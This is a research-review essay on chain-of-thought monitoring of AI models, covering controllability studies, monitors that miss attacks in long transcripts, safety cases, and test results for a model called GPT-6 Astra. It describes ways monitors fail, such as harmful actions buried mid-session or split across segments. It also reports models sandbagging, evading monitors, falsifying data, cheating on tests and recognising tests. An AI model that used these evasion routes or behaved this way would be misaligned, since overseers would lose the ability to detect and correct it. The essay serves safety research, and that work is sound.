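A model that can control its chain of thought could also make it less informative on purpose. CoT controllability is the degree to which a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought while still solving the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured it with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply.

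The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. They had understood the instructions, since their reasoning often included statements that they were failing to comply, yet they continued to fail. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, but control got worse with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. For one version of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

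OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. The tests are also only a stand-in, since writing in lowercase is quite different from leaving out a plan, and a model may be better at one than the other.

Eight months later, Pachocki and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning had lowered it. Both findings may be right, because OLMo-3 was a small model and its training covered only mathematics, where nothing rewards a model for following instructions about style. Commercial models get much more varied training. Still, the March result is no longer a reason to expect more reinforcement learning to keep controllability low.

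Not every developer's models started with low scores. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its chain of thought than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist.

High controllability matters mainly if models use it without being asked. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b would do so. They fine-tuned it to write its mathematical reasoning in various styles, which also made it much better at following other instructions about its reasoning. Nothing in the training data concerned monitors or concealment. They then gave it a hidden side task alongside its main task and had a monitor look for signs of the side task in the chain of thought.

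When neither model was told to conceal anything, the monitor's average g-mean² was 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the fine-tuned one. When the models were told to conceal the side task, the score fell to 0.22 for the fine-tuned model and changed relatively little for the original. Harmless-looking training on style had weakened the monitor as a side effect, and Yong and colleagues could not identify the mechanism.

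The need for written reasoning in the side task limited the damage to monitoring, even though the fine-tuned model had unusual control over its text. Without an instruction to conceal, the model scored 0.07 below the original on physics problems it could solve only with a chain of thought, and 0.16 below on those it could solve without one.

Control can also help the monitor. When Yong and colleagues told the fine-tuned model to state any hidden objective or outside influence in its reasoning, monitorability recovered substantially, and on one test it exceeded the original model's. A developer can easily add such an instruction, but it helps only as long as the model follows it.

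### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

If training can make a chain of thought less informative, it may also be able to make it more informative. The direct approach is to reward the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but earlier attempts brought only small, inconsistent gains. The model could also adapt to one particular monitor, so *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which compares three ways of training for monitorability, uses one model as the judge during reinforcement learning and three others as monitors in the evaluation.

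Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, leave the monitor out of training. Like Levy, they regard the chain of thought as an intermediate product of the model's computation. Training shapes it to produce good answers, so monitoring works only if the information the monitor needs happens to survive. Since nobody can list in advance every kind of misbehavior a monitor might have to catch, they try to preserve as much information about the output as possible.

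Their measure is conditional mutual information. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. Then

I(O; Z | X) = average of log [ p(O | X, Z) / p(O | X) ]

is the amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces one's uncertainty about the output, for someone who already has the prompt. It is zero if the text adds nothing.

To estimate it, the researchers sample n chains of thought z₁, …, zₙ for the same prompt x, with their outputs o₁, …, oₙ. The reward for the i-th pair is

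rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ],

where π is the probability that the model itself gives to an output and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. In words, the reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after a typical chain for the same prompt.

Suppose a coding model attempts the same repair four times and edits the tests in one attempt. For simplicity, treat the edit as a single token. If the edit has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.275) ≈ 1.07. If all four chains are so vague that the edit is equally likely after each, the reward is ln 1 = 0. Training therefore favors reasoning that shows the model is about to edit the tests.

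Two additions make the method more robust. A good average can include a few very uninformative chains of thought, so the training concentrates on the least informative 75 percent. Chains above that cutoff all get the same reward, so the model gains nothing by making them more informative.

The other addition guards against a private code. A model could raise its mutual information by giving words new meanings, so that the text would predict the output for the model but not for a reader. The researchers therefore limit how much the output that follows a given chain of thought may change. The full problem is to

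maximize R(θ) subject to D(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε.

θ stands for the model's weights, R for the reward on the less informative chains, and π_ref for the model before this training. D is the χ² divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the outputs of the old and new models after the same prompt and chain of thought. If a passage used to lead to an honest repair, it must still lead to one most of the time, so the model can't easily change what the passage means.

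The model can improve in two ways under this constraint. It can behave as before but disclose more, which the researchers call revelation, or it can change its reasoning and therefore its behavior, which they call replacement.

### How much monitorability comes back

Anwar and colleagues first compressed the reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B by rewarding short chains of thought for 200 steps. Another model rated the chains from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, and the geometric mean of the two ratings served as the monitorability score. The share of the loss that the new training recovered is

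recovery = (M_post − M_comp) / (M_base − M_comp),

where M_base, M_comp and M_post are the average scores before compression, after compression and after the repair. The training used problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, and AIME is competition mathematics. The repaired scores in the table follow from the other figures.

| Test | Before compression | Compressed | Repaired | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
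|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA, the repair restored more than half of the lost monitorability and used up about a fifth of the saved tokens. It carried over to other subjects, but less well to competition mathematics. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved. But the monitorability losses were small to begin with, and simply rewarding longer chains of thought was competitive with the new method in this experiment.

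Length can't explain the results for a model whose reasoning had become misleading. The researchers had trained this small coding model under pressure from a monitor. It cheated in 86.3 percent of its attempts, and a monitor reading its chain of thought caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the repair, the model cheated in 26.6 percent of attempts. The monitor caught 37.4 percent of those, so it still missed most of the cheating, and its false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent of honest attempts. Rewarding length alone produced chains about as long, but the monitor caught just 3.9 percent of the cheating. Most of the improvement in behavior came from the model replacing other reasoning with more of the kind that had already led it to correct programs.

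A third model had learned from made-up documents to deny product defects to customers and to make its reasoning about this harder to follow. After the repair, its denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent of the relevant conversations, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5 to 93.1 percent.

Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning had become more faithful. Before the repair, the coding model often described a general solution but wrote a program that hard-coded the test answers. Afterward, its descriptions matched its programs more often, and cutting its chain of thought short changed the outcome more. On three sets of harmful requests, a different model's reasoning became more consistent with its final responses, but the responses did not depend more strongly on the reasoning.

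These results don't contradict Koller's theorem, because mutual information concerns whether the text contains the evidence, and strange language can be highly informative to a model that has learned to use it. Anwar and colleagues treat legibility as a separate problem that their objective does not solve. The limit on changes in meaning discourages new private codes but does not remove one the model had before the repair.

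The method also helps least with misbehavior that a given prompt always triggers. If a model edits the tests in every attempt at a problem, the edit is equally likely after all of its chains of thought, so the formula gives zero reward whether or not the model mentions the edit. The method has been tested mainly on single responses rather than on long sequences of actions, where sampling and scoring many alternatives takes much more computation. The paper that introduced it leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that is actively trying to evade monitoring.

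## What changes when the reasoning is very long?

On single problems, a long chain of thought is usually easier to monitor than a short one. When OpenAI let its models think for longer, monitors became better at predicting what the models had done. A model that writes more about a decision tends to leave more evidence about it. In its controllability tests, OpenAI also found that models have less control over their reasoning text when they reason for longer.

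OpenAI also examined whether using a smaller model that thinks for longer would make monitoring easier. It pretrained a family of models with compute spanning two orders of magnitude, trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model at high effort could be about as capable as a large one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. This fits the idea that a larger network does more computation per token and so can do more of its reasoning in its activations.

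The small model needs more compute to reach the same level as the large one, and OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax. For example, if the small model uses a fifth as much compute per token but writes ten times as many tokens, each answer takes twice as much compute. If the developer instead used the same amount of compute to let the large model think longer, the answers would be slightly better but harder to monitor. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The comparison also ignores the extra time users would have to wait.

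Token count is a poor guide to monitorability when comparing different models. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models to reason more briefly. The models mostly kept mentioning the outside influences on their answers, perhaps because one sentence is enough to say that a user's opinion mattered. Where monitorability fell, the loss depended on how much training had shortened the chain of thought relative to the original model's, not on its absolute length.

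In all these tests, most of the text concerns the question the monitor has to judge. An agent working on a software project for a day produces hundreds of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them may be irrelevant to the one action that matters.

### Monitors miss more in long transcripts

In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger measured how irrelevant text affects a monitor by putting 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work in front of transcripts in which a coding agent maliciously disables a firewall. The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with prompts adjusted to keep false alarms on harmless transcripts below 2 percent. With the added text, the monitors missed the attack 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

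The monitors missed even obvious attacks. The researchers took a real coding transcript and added a command that sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. No monitor caught every such command in the long version of the transcript. Attacks in the middle were the hardest to find. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall attack and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended thinking caught only 5 percent of the attacks, though Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did much better. Newer models may have improved. But if the weakness persists, an agent that can't get a harmful action past its monitor early in a session might succeed by waiting until later.

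A monitor can also fail by becoming suspicious of everything. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, had seven Claude models rate an agent's bank transfers for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured the gap

Δ = (average score of harmful runs) − (average score of harmless runs).

The transcripts were lengthened by adding harmless searches through emails and files. Above 50,000 tokens, the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to zero, so its scores were nearly useless for telling the two kinds of run apart. The added searches also changed the mix of tools that the agent appeared to use, so length may not be the only cause.

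Some monitors handle long transcripts much better than others. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked seven models to detect a data leak by comparing two runs of the same request. As the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, two models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved. Accuracy on short transcripts did not predict which models would get worse, so a developer has to test a monitor at the transcript lengths expected in use.

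Martin and Roger's attacks each took up only a short stretch of the transcript. Evidence scattered over a long run is probably harder to find. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with ordinary mistakes instead of attacks. It contains 1,140 failed agent runs, averaging 156 steps, in which people marked the step that introduced the decisive error. In one run, a travel-planning agent treats the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later steps check the budget and correct a different sum, but the room price stays wrong.

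A language model that read the whole log at once named the exact step in 7.6 percent of the runs, and the best of five existing methods did so in 13.2 percent. People find this difficult too, since pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step only 40.3 percent of the time. All the methods did best on the shortest runs, but those runs came from a different mix of tasks, so this is only weak evidence that longer runs are harder.

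There is little direct evidence on long chains of thought. Yang and colleagues' monitors had no access to the agent's private reasoning, and the other experiments mostly tested how well models detect bad actions and errors in agents' transcripts. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did test models on reasoning text in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, and the models became clearly worse at finding errors as the chains grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. But the models are now old, the chains are short by the standards of today's agents, and finding a faulty calculation is different from finding a harmful plan.

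### A thousand chances for a false alarm

False alarms accumulate over a long run in the same way as mislabeled messages in the bank assistant's conversations. If each check of a harmless run has a probability α of raising one, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 0.1 percent and 1,000 checks, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent, the developer needs α = 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.001 percent, a hundred times lower.

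| False alarms per check | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Xu derives the same kind of formula for a monitor that compares many parts of two runs and raises an alarm if any part differs. In the experiment, monitors that followed this rule flagged 75.7 percent of harmless cases.

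The developer can lower α by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more harmful steps. Suppose its scores for harmless and harmful steps follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages four standard deviations apart. If the threshold is set so that the monitor flags 0.1 percent of harmless steps, it catches 82 percent of harmful ones. If the threshold is raised so that it flags only 0.001 percent of harmless steps, it catches 40 percent of harmful ones.

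Real checks are rarely independent. For example, if an agent is testing a company's defenses with permission, the same suspicious-looking vocabulary may set off the monitor repeatedly. Suppose the 1,000 checks fall into 50 blocks of 20, and all the checks in a block always give the same result. The run then has only 50 independent chances of a false alarm, and the probability of at least one drops from 63 percent to about 5 percent. If all 1,000 checks always gave the same result, the probability would be 0.1 percent.

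Correlated errors also make repeated checks less useful for catching harm. A monitor that catches a harmful plan half the time would have a 97 percent chance of catching it at least once in five independent checks. But if it misses the plan because it can't recognize the technique, it will probably miss it all five times.

A second stage of review can reduce false alarms without raising the first monitor's threshold. If a stronger monitor reviews every alarm and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false ones, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001 percent per check, or about 1 percent per run of 1,000 checks. The stronger monitor reviews only about one passage per harmless run. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If the second confirms half of the first's false alarms, 39 percent of harmless runs still end with a confirmed alarm. The second monitor will also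 dismiss some real alarms, so the pair catches less than the first monitor alone.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, describes a production system of this kind that protects a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. An activation probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The combination helps because the two make somewhat different errors. The system refuses only 0.05 percent of production traffic. The digest also reports Google DeepMind's finding that probes trained on short inputs fail badly on long ones, so a first-stage probe may miss more in long runs.

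### Checking a log and reading prose

A long record can be easy to check. Suppose a program logs its complete state after every step, including every variable and the current position in the code. A checker that has the program's rules can verify each step by comparing two neighboring entries. The millionth step is no harder to check than the first, and several computers can check different parts of the log at once. The checks are exact, so α is zero and false alarms do not accumulate.

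In the earlier cups example, a complete log gives the ball's position after every swap, and each entry follows from the previous entry and one swap. A model that reasons in prose might instead write, "After the first forty swaps, the ball is back under cup 2." A monitor has to work through forty swaps itself to check that sentence.

Some gaps in the written reasoning are harmless, like the omitted 2 × 2 = 4 in the example from Guan and colleagues. But more capable models can skip larger steps. A weaker monitor may then need a long chain of thought of its own to reconstruct them, or it may have to accept the result unchecked.

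Prose also refers back over long distances. An agent may write that a backup is safe to delete "as shown above", referring to a test 200,000 tokens earlier in which it has since found a fault. The monitor therefore has to keep track of which claims still hold. In the chains that He, Li and colleagues collected, people judged 27 percent of the sections redundant and about 68 percent of the models' reflections on their own work useless. A monitor still has to read all this text, because it can't identify the important parts beforehand.

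A complete log is better than prose only for checking that the program followed its rules. Every step in the log can be correct even if the program deletes an archive that it should have kept. To find out what a long series of correct steps is meant to achieve, a monitor has to look at many of them together, whether they are in a log or in prose.

### Segments, summaries and limits

The most thorough way to monitor a long run is to reread the whole transcript after each action. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks help because the monitor can read a harmful action while it is still near the end of the transcript. But rereading can take a lot of computation. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each adds 500 tokens, the final transcript has 500,000 tokens, and rereading it after every action means processing about 250 million. The monitor can avoid much of this work by storing its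 intermediate results. Checking only after every 50th action reduces the total to about 5 million tokens, but the agent may then take 49 more actions after a harmful one before the next check.

Reminders take fewer resources. Martin and Roger inserted one after each tool call, telling the monitor to look for harmful actions. This helped the monitor catch the obvious attacks, but not the firewall attacks when they had 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on artificial examples greatly improved its detection of very similar attacks, but did not clearly improve its detection of the firewall attacks.

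Another option is to divide the transcript into segments and score each one separately. The total reading then grows only in proportion to the length of the run, and each segment can be short enough for the monitor to read reliably. More context isn't always better, even in short runs. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents in runs of up to 20 steps, a language-model judge caught 62 percent of the bad cases when it saw the five preceding steps and 60 percent when it saw all the preceding steps. The difference is small, but it suggests that most of the useful context was in the recent steps.

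Splitting the reasoning into segments loses the connections between distant passages. In one of Yang and colleagues' test cases, an agent prohibited from transferring $9,500 instead makes three payments of $3,100, with harmless messages in between. If each payment falls into a different segment, no segment contains the pattern. The monitor could read segments in combination, but a run with 50 segments has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

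The position of the cuts matters too. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that fixed-length segments can separate an action from its result and so distort the evaluation. Its method cuts only at safe places unless a segment would otherwise exceed the maximum length, and it carries some memory from one segment to the next.

A running summary extends this memory to the whole run. After each segment, the monitor updates its notes, then reads them together with the next segment. But it has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent sends money to an email address that differs from the right one by a single letter. If the summary records only "paid Jake", that evidence is lost. The risk of losing a detail also grows with the number of updates. If each update has a 99 percent chance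 of keeping a particular detail, the detail has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 updates.

Yang and colleagues got better results with a more structured summary, which they call a ledger. One model extracts the relevant facts from the transcript without judging them, and a second model gives a suspicion score based only on the ledger. For Sonnet 4.5, this widened the score gap between harmful and harmless runs from about zero to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even above 50,000 tokens. However, the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what sort of facts to look for, and they couldn't do this for unknown kinds of misbehavior. The ledger's neutral wording also sometimes made the split payments look innocent to the second model.

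Summaries are safer when used as an index to the original text. Zhang and colleagues have a model summarize each segment and flag suspicious steps, then retrieve the original records of those steps, along with earlier instructions that may have caused the error. A final call to the model compares these records and instructions. This raised the share of errors located exactly from 13.2 to 24.1 percent, so the method still missed the exact location in about three quarters of the runs. If the summaries don't point to the right step, the final call may not include it.

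If tests show that a monitor is reliable up to 100,000 tokens, the developer can avoid the problem by setting a hard limit that ends every run there, but some tasks will remain unfinished. A new run could continue the work from a handover note, but the monitored model would write that note, and it may omit a plan that spans several runs. A monitor that reads each run separately can then miss the plan, just as a monitor that reads a single run in separate segments can miss a plan that spans them.

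## Can monitoring support a safety case in place of a proof?

A developer who cannot prove a model safe, and whose monitors miss some misbehavior, must still decide whether to release it, and can justify that decision with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

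A safety case starts from a specific claim, such as "this coding agent will not copy its own weights to an outside server while our staff are using it". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, for example test results. Anyone who doubts the main claim can then look for the smaller claim that is wrong.

### An argument with two premises

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, distinguishes four kinds of safety case, from the easiest to make to the hardest:

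- **Inability:** the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control:** it may be capable, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it is capable and nothing would stop it, but there is good evidence that it would not choose to.
- **Deference:** another AI system, which the developer trusts, vouches for it.

Until 2025, developers relied mostly on the argument that their models were unable to cause serious harm. That argument fails once models are capable enough, so Schulz asked whether chain-of-thought monitoring could support a control case or a trustworthiness case. A control case relies on running the monitor while people use the model. For a trustworthiness case, testers try to provoke bad behavior before release and read the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions.

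Either way, the developer treats the absence of harmful thoughts in the text as evidence, and models often leave things out of their text. Schulz's answer is to rely on the text only where the model needs it. The argument has two premises:

1. The model cannot cause the harm in question without written reasoning.
2. If it does the necessary reasoning in writing, the monitor will catch it.

If both are true, the model cannot cause the harm undetected. The argument requires only that the monitor detect any reasoning that leads to this particular harm, not that the chain of thought be faithful in general. A developer needs an argument for every route to catastrophe, and routes that involve no readable reasoning need a different kind.

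To support the first premise, the developer runs the usual tests for dangerous capabilities with the chain of thought switched off. These tests overstate what the model can do without written reasoning if it can still work through intermediate steps in its answer. They understate it if the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), or if it isn't given meaningless filler tokens that it could have used for extra parallel computation.

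The second premise calls for tests of whether the model can hide its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues ran such tests and gave the models increasing help, from an explanation of the monitoring to reinforcement learning against the monitor. With enough of that training, the models evaded the monitor completely. Schulz argues that, for a control case, the model should fail to evade the monitor even with every kind of help that fits in a prompt, because a widely used model will eventually encounter descriptions of how to evade monitoring, including research papers. Ordinary training may also have already pushed the model toward hiding its reasoning about as strongly as the test did, which is harder to assess because nobody has a rigorous way to compare the two.

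Doubts about the premises add up. If a developer thinks the first and second premises each have a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 10 percent.

A model can also pass both kinds of test and still be dangerous. The coding agent that leaves out one access check can't move the database with its chain of thought switched off, so it can't do any harm in that condition. With the chain switched on, it hides no reasoning that a test could detect. The monitor still doesn't catch it, so the second premise is false for this agent, but a developer who tests only whether the model can disguise long reasoning won't discover this.

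### No misses in 3,000 tests

Suppose a developer stages 3,000 attempts at misbehavior and the monitor catches all of them. If the monitor's true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

For p = 0.1 percent, this is just under 5 percent. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent. In general, n tests without a miss put the limit at

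p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a miss. A single miss in 3,000 tests would raise the limit from 0.10 to about 0.16 percent.

The calculation depends heavily on the test cases being independent. If the developer wrote 30 scenarios and made 100 versions of each by changing names and file paths, the monitor may catch either all the versions of a scenario or none. In that case there are only 30 independent cases, and the limit is 9.5 percent.

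The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If the developer drew the tests from known kinds of sabotage, the limit doesn't cover kinds nobody thought of. A model that can recognize tests is a bigger problem. If it evades the monitor only when it doesn't detect a test, the monitor could catch all 3,000 attempts in testing and still miss every attempt in real use. More tests of the same kind won't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often the monitor misses attempts in testing.

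Unlike a safety case based on monitoring, a proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, including those nobody imagined, and it does not depend on whether the model notices it is being tested. A proof also stays valid as long as the system stays the same, whereas a new way to evade the monitor can invalidate a safety case. But a safety case can address a claim like "the model will not sabotage our research", which nobody can state exactly enough to prove.

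A safety case can combine monitoring with proofs of some of its claims. For example, a developer might prove that the software will block every delete command after the agent has read a secret file, or that the model's architecture can't carry out more than 12,000 steps between two tokens. Neither proof would establish that the monitor interprets its input correctly, and the developer still has only tests as evidence for that.

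### How the premises aged

OpenAI uses this kind of reasoning. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitoring had been the company's "primary bet" for checking how its models' good behavior carries over to new situations. Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues called monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases and predicted, in the same paper, that it would decline.

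GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how quickly such a case can weaken. OpenAI published the model's safety tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, contributed some of the results.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Math time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
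| Instructions about the chain of thought obeyed, at 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about the chain of thought obeyed (AISI's own test) | 48% | 93% |
| Sandbagging that a CoT-only monitor caught when the model had instructions to evade it | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The first row bears on the first premise. At the nine-month doubling time that Greenblatt measured in 2025, a rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would have taken more than two years. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the test problems may have been in its training data. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only competition mathematics, so a developer would have to test separately whether the model could, say, break into a server without writing anything down. Still, a safety case that cites last year's tests of silent ability clearly needs new ones.

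The other rows are evidence about the second premise. In March 2026, the highest controllability score OpenAI reported was 15.4 percent. Six months later, Astra scored far above that, although it too has less control over its chain of thought as its reasoning gets longer. OpenAI found that this ability grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and it does not attribute the increase to Astra's architecture, but it was still looking for the cause.

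Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' evaluations with three monitors. One was given only the chain of thought, one only the actions and outputs, and one everything. With the two monitors that were given the chain of thought, Astra's average scores were lower than Sol's at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from shorter chains of thought that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and from chains that were empty or nearly empty. Astra's score mostly recovered when it wrote more, but on two tests it stayed below Sol's even at equal length. In those cases, a change in the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change.

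In a further experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and varied whether the prompt mentioned the monitor, which read only the chain of thought. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, the monitor caught every successful attack. When the prompt mentioned the monitor, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. This is a problem for a safety case because a deployed model may well know or guess that someone is reading its reasoning.

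One result strongly supports the second premise. OpenAI gave Astra a programming task and a hidden mathematics problem that needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and told it to keep the monitor from finding out that it was working on the problem. Astra solved problems of this kind, but a monitor with access to everything always detected it. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot yet conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion is therefore probably limited to misbehavior that needs no chain of thought. The monitor's task was easier than most, because it was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics. The conclusion also doesn't quite cover the agent with the missing access check, which needs a chain of thought for its task but not for its sabotage.

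### What a view of the actions adds

In practice, OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as reasoning, which made them much harder to evade. In one set of tests, where Astra had instructions to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own infrastructure during ordinary coding work, it evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought much more often than Sol did. Against a sensitive monitor that read the whole run, its evasion rate was only slightly above zero. In another set, where Astra had to break out of a restricted environment, it never got past the monitor that read the whole run. That monitor also caught every attack on the decoy system.

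The sensitive monitor in the sabotage tests was allowed to raise many false alarms. OpenAI's production system has to be more selective, and only its most urgent alarms page the security team. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below the level that triggers a page. This matters more to a safety case than whether some monitor could in principle have noticed the sabotage, because staff may not look at a low-priority alarm until after the damage is done.

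Astra scored higher than Sol with the monitor that saw only actions. This was partly real progress, since on two tests Astra's answers acknowledged more openly what had influenced them. On another test, Astra scored higher only because it was worse at hiding stolen figures, and a later model may hide them better.

Actions reveal much less about sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. On a quiz about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent when told to. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which had access to the full run, caught almost none of this sandbagging from either model. On coding tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, and 2.1 percent when Astra was told to evade detection. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to reliably catch covert sandbagging by the model.

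This makes the two-premise argument circular. The first premise rests on tests of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and those tests are informative only if the model is trying. The developer would like to check this by reading the model's reasoning, but the model writes little or none in these tests. A model could also mislead the developer by sandbagging on tests of monitorability. Astra made itself somewhat harder to monitor when told to, but could not make itself easier to monitor on request.

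Most of these experiments measured Astra's ability to evade monitors when told to. None shows that it does so of its own accord in ordinary use. A control case has to consider what the model is able to do, because the case is supposed to hold even if the model has bad intentions.

### OpenAI's grounds for releasing Astra

OpenAI explained why it released Astra despite these results. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the main protection against misbehavior and monitoring as an additional layer. In Schulz's terms, the company relies more on a trustworthiness case than on a control case.

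The main evidence for that case is a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, let each model write the next turn with simulated tools, and had a monitor rate the behavior from 0 to 4. A 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor gave Astra 34 ratings of 3 and Sol 73. It gave neither model a 4, which is for behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

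The monitor raised no such flag in 54,218 tasks, so by the formula above, the rate of flags is below about one in 18,000, with 95 percent confidence. The rate of such plans could be higher, because a plan that the monitor doesn't recognize produces no flag, and the tests of evasion suggest that Astra is better than Sol at avoiding recognition. OpenAI added a note to the system card six days after its release, warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

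Models' ability to recognize tests is a problem here too. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, against 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded all the cases where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it can remove only the cases where the model wrote down its suspicion. A trustworthiness case therefore also weakens when the chain of thought becomes less informative.

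Outside testers got mixed results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo had only three days and did not regard the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way. AISI put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its actions.

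OpenAI expects that if later models lose monitorability at a similar rate, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many forms of misbehavior. It says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It has not said where that limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether the next model has crossed it.

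### The AI Security Institute's two reports

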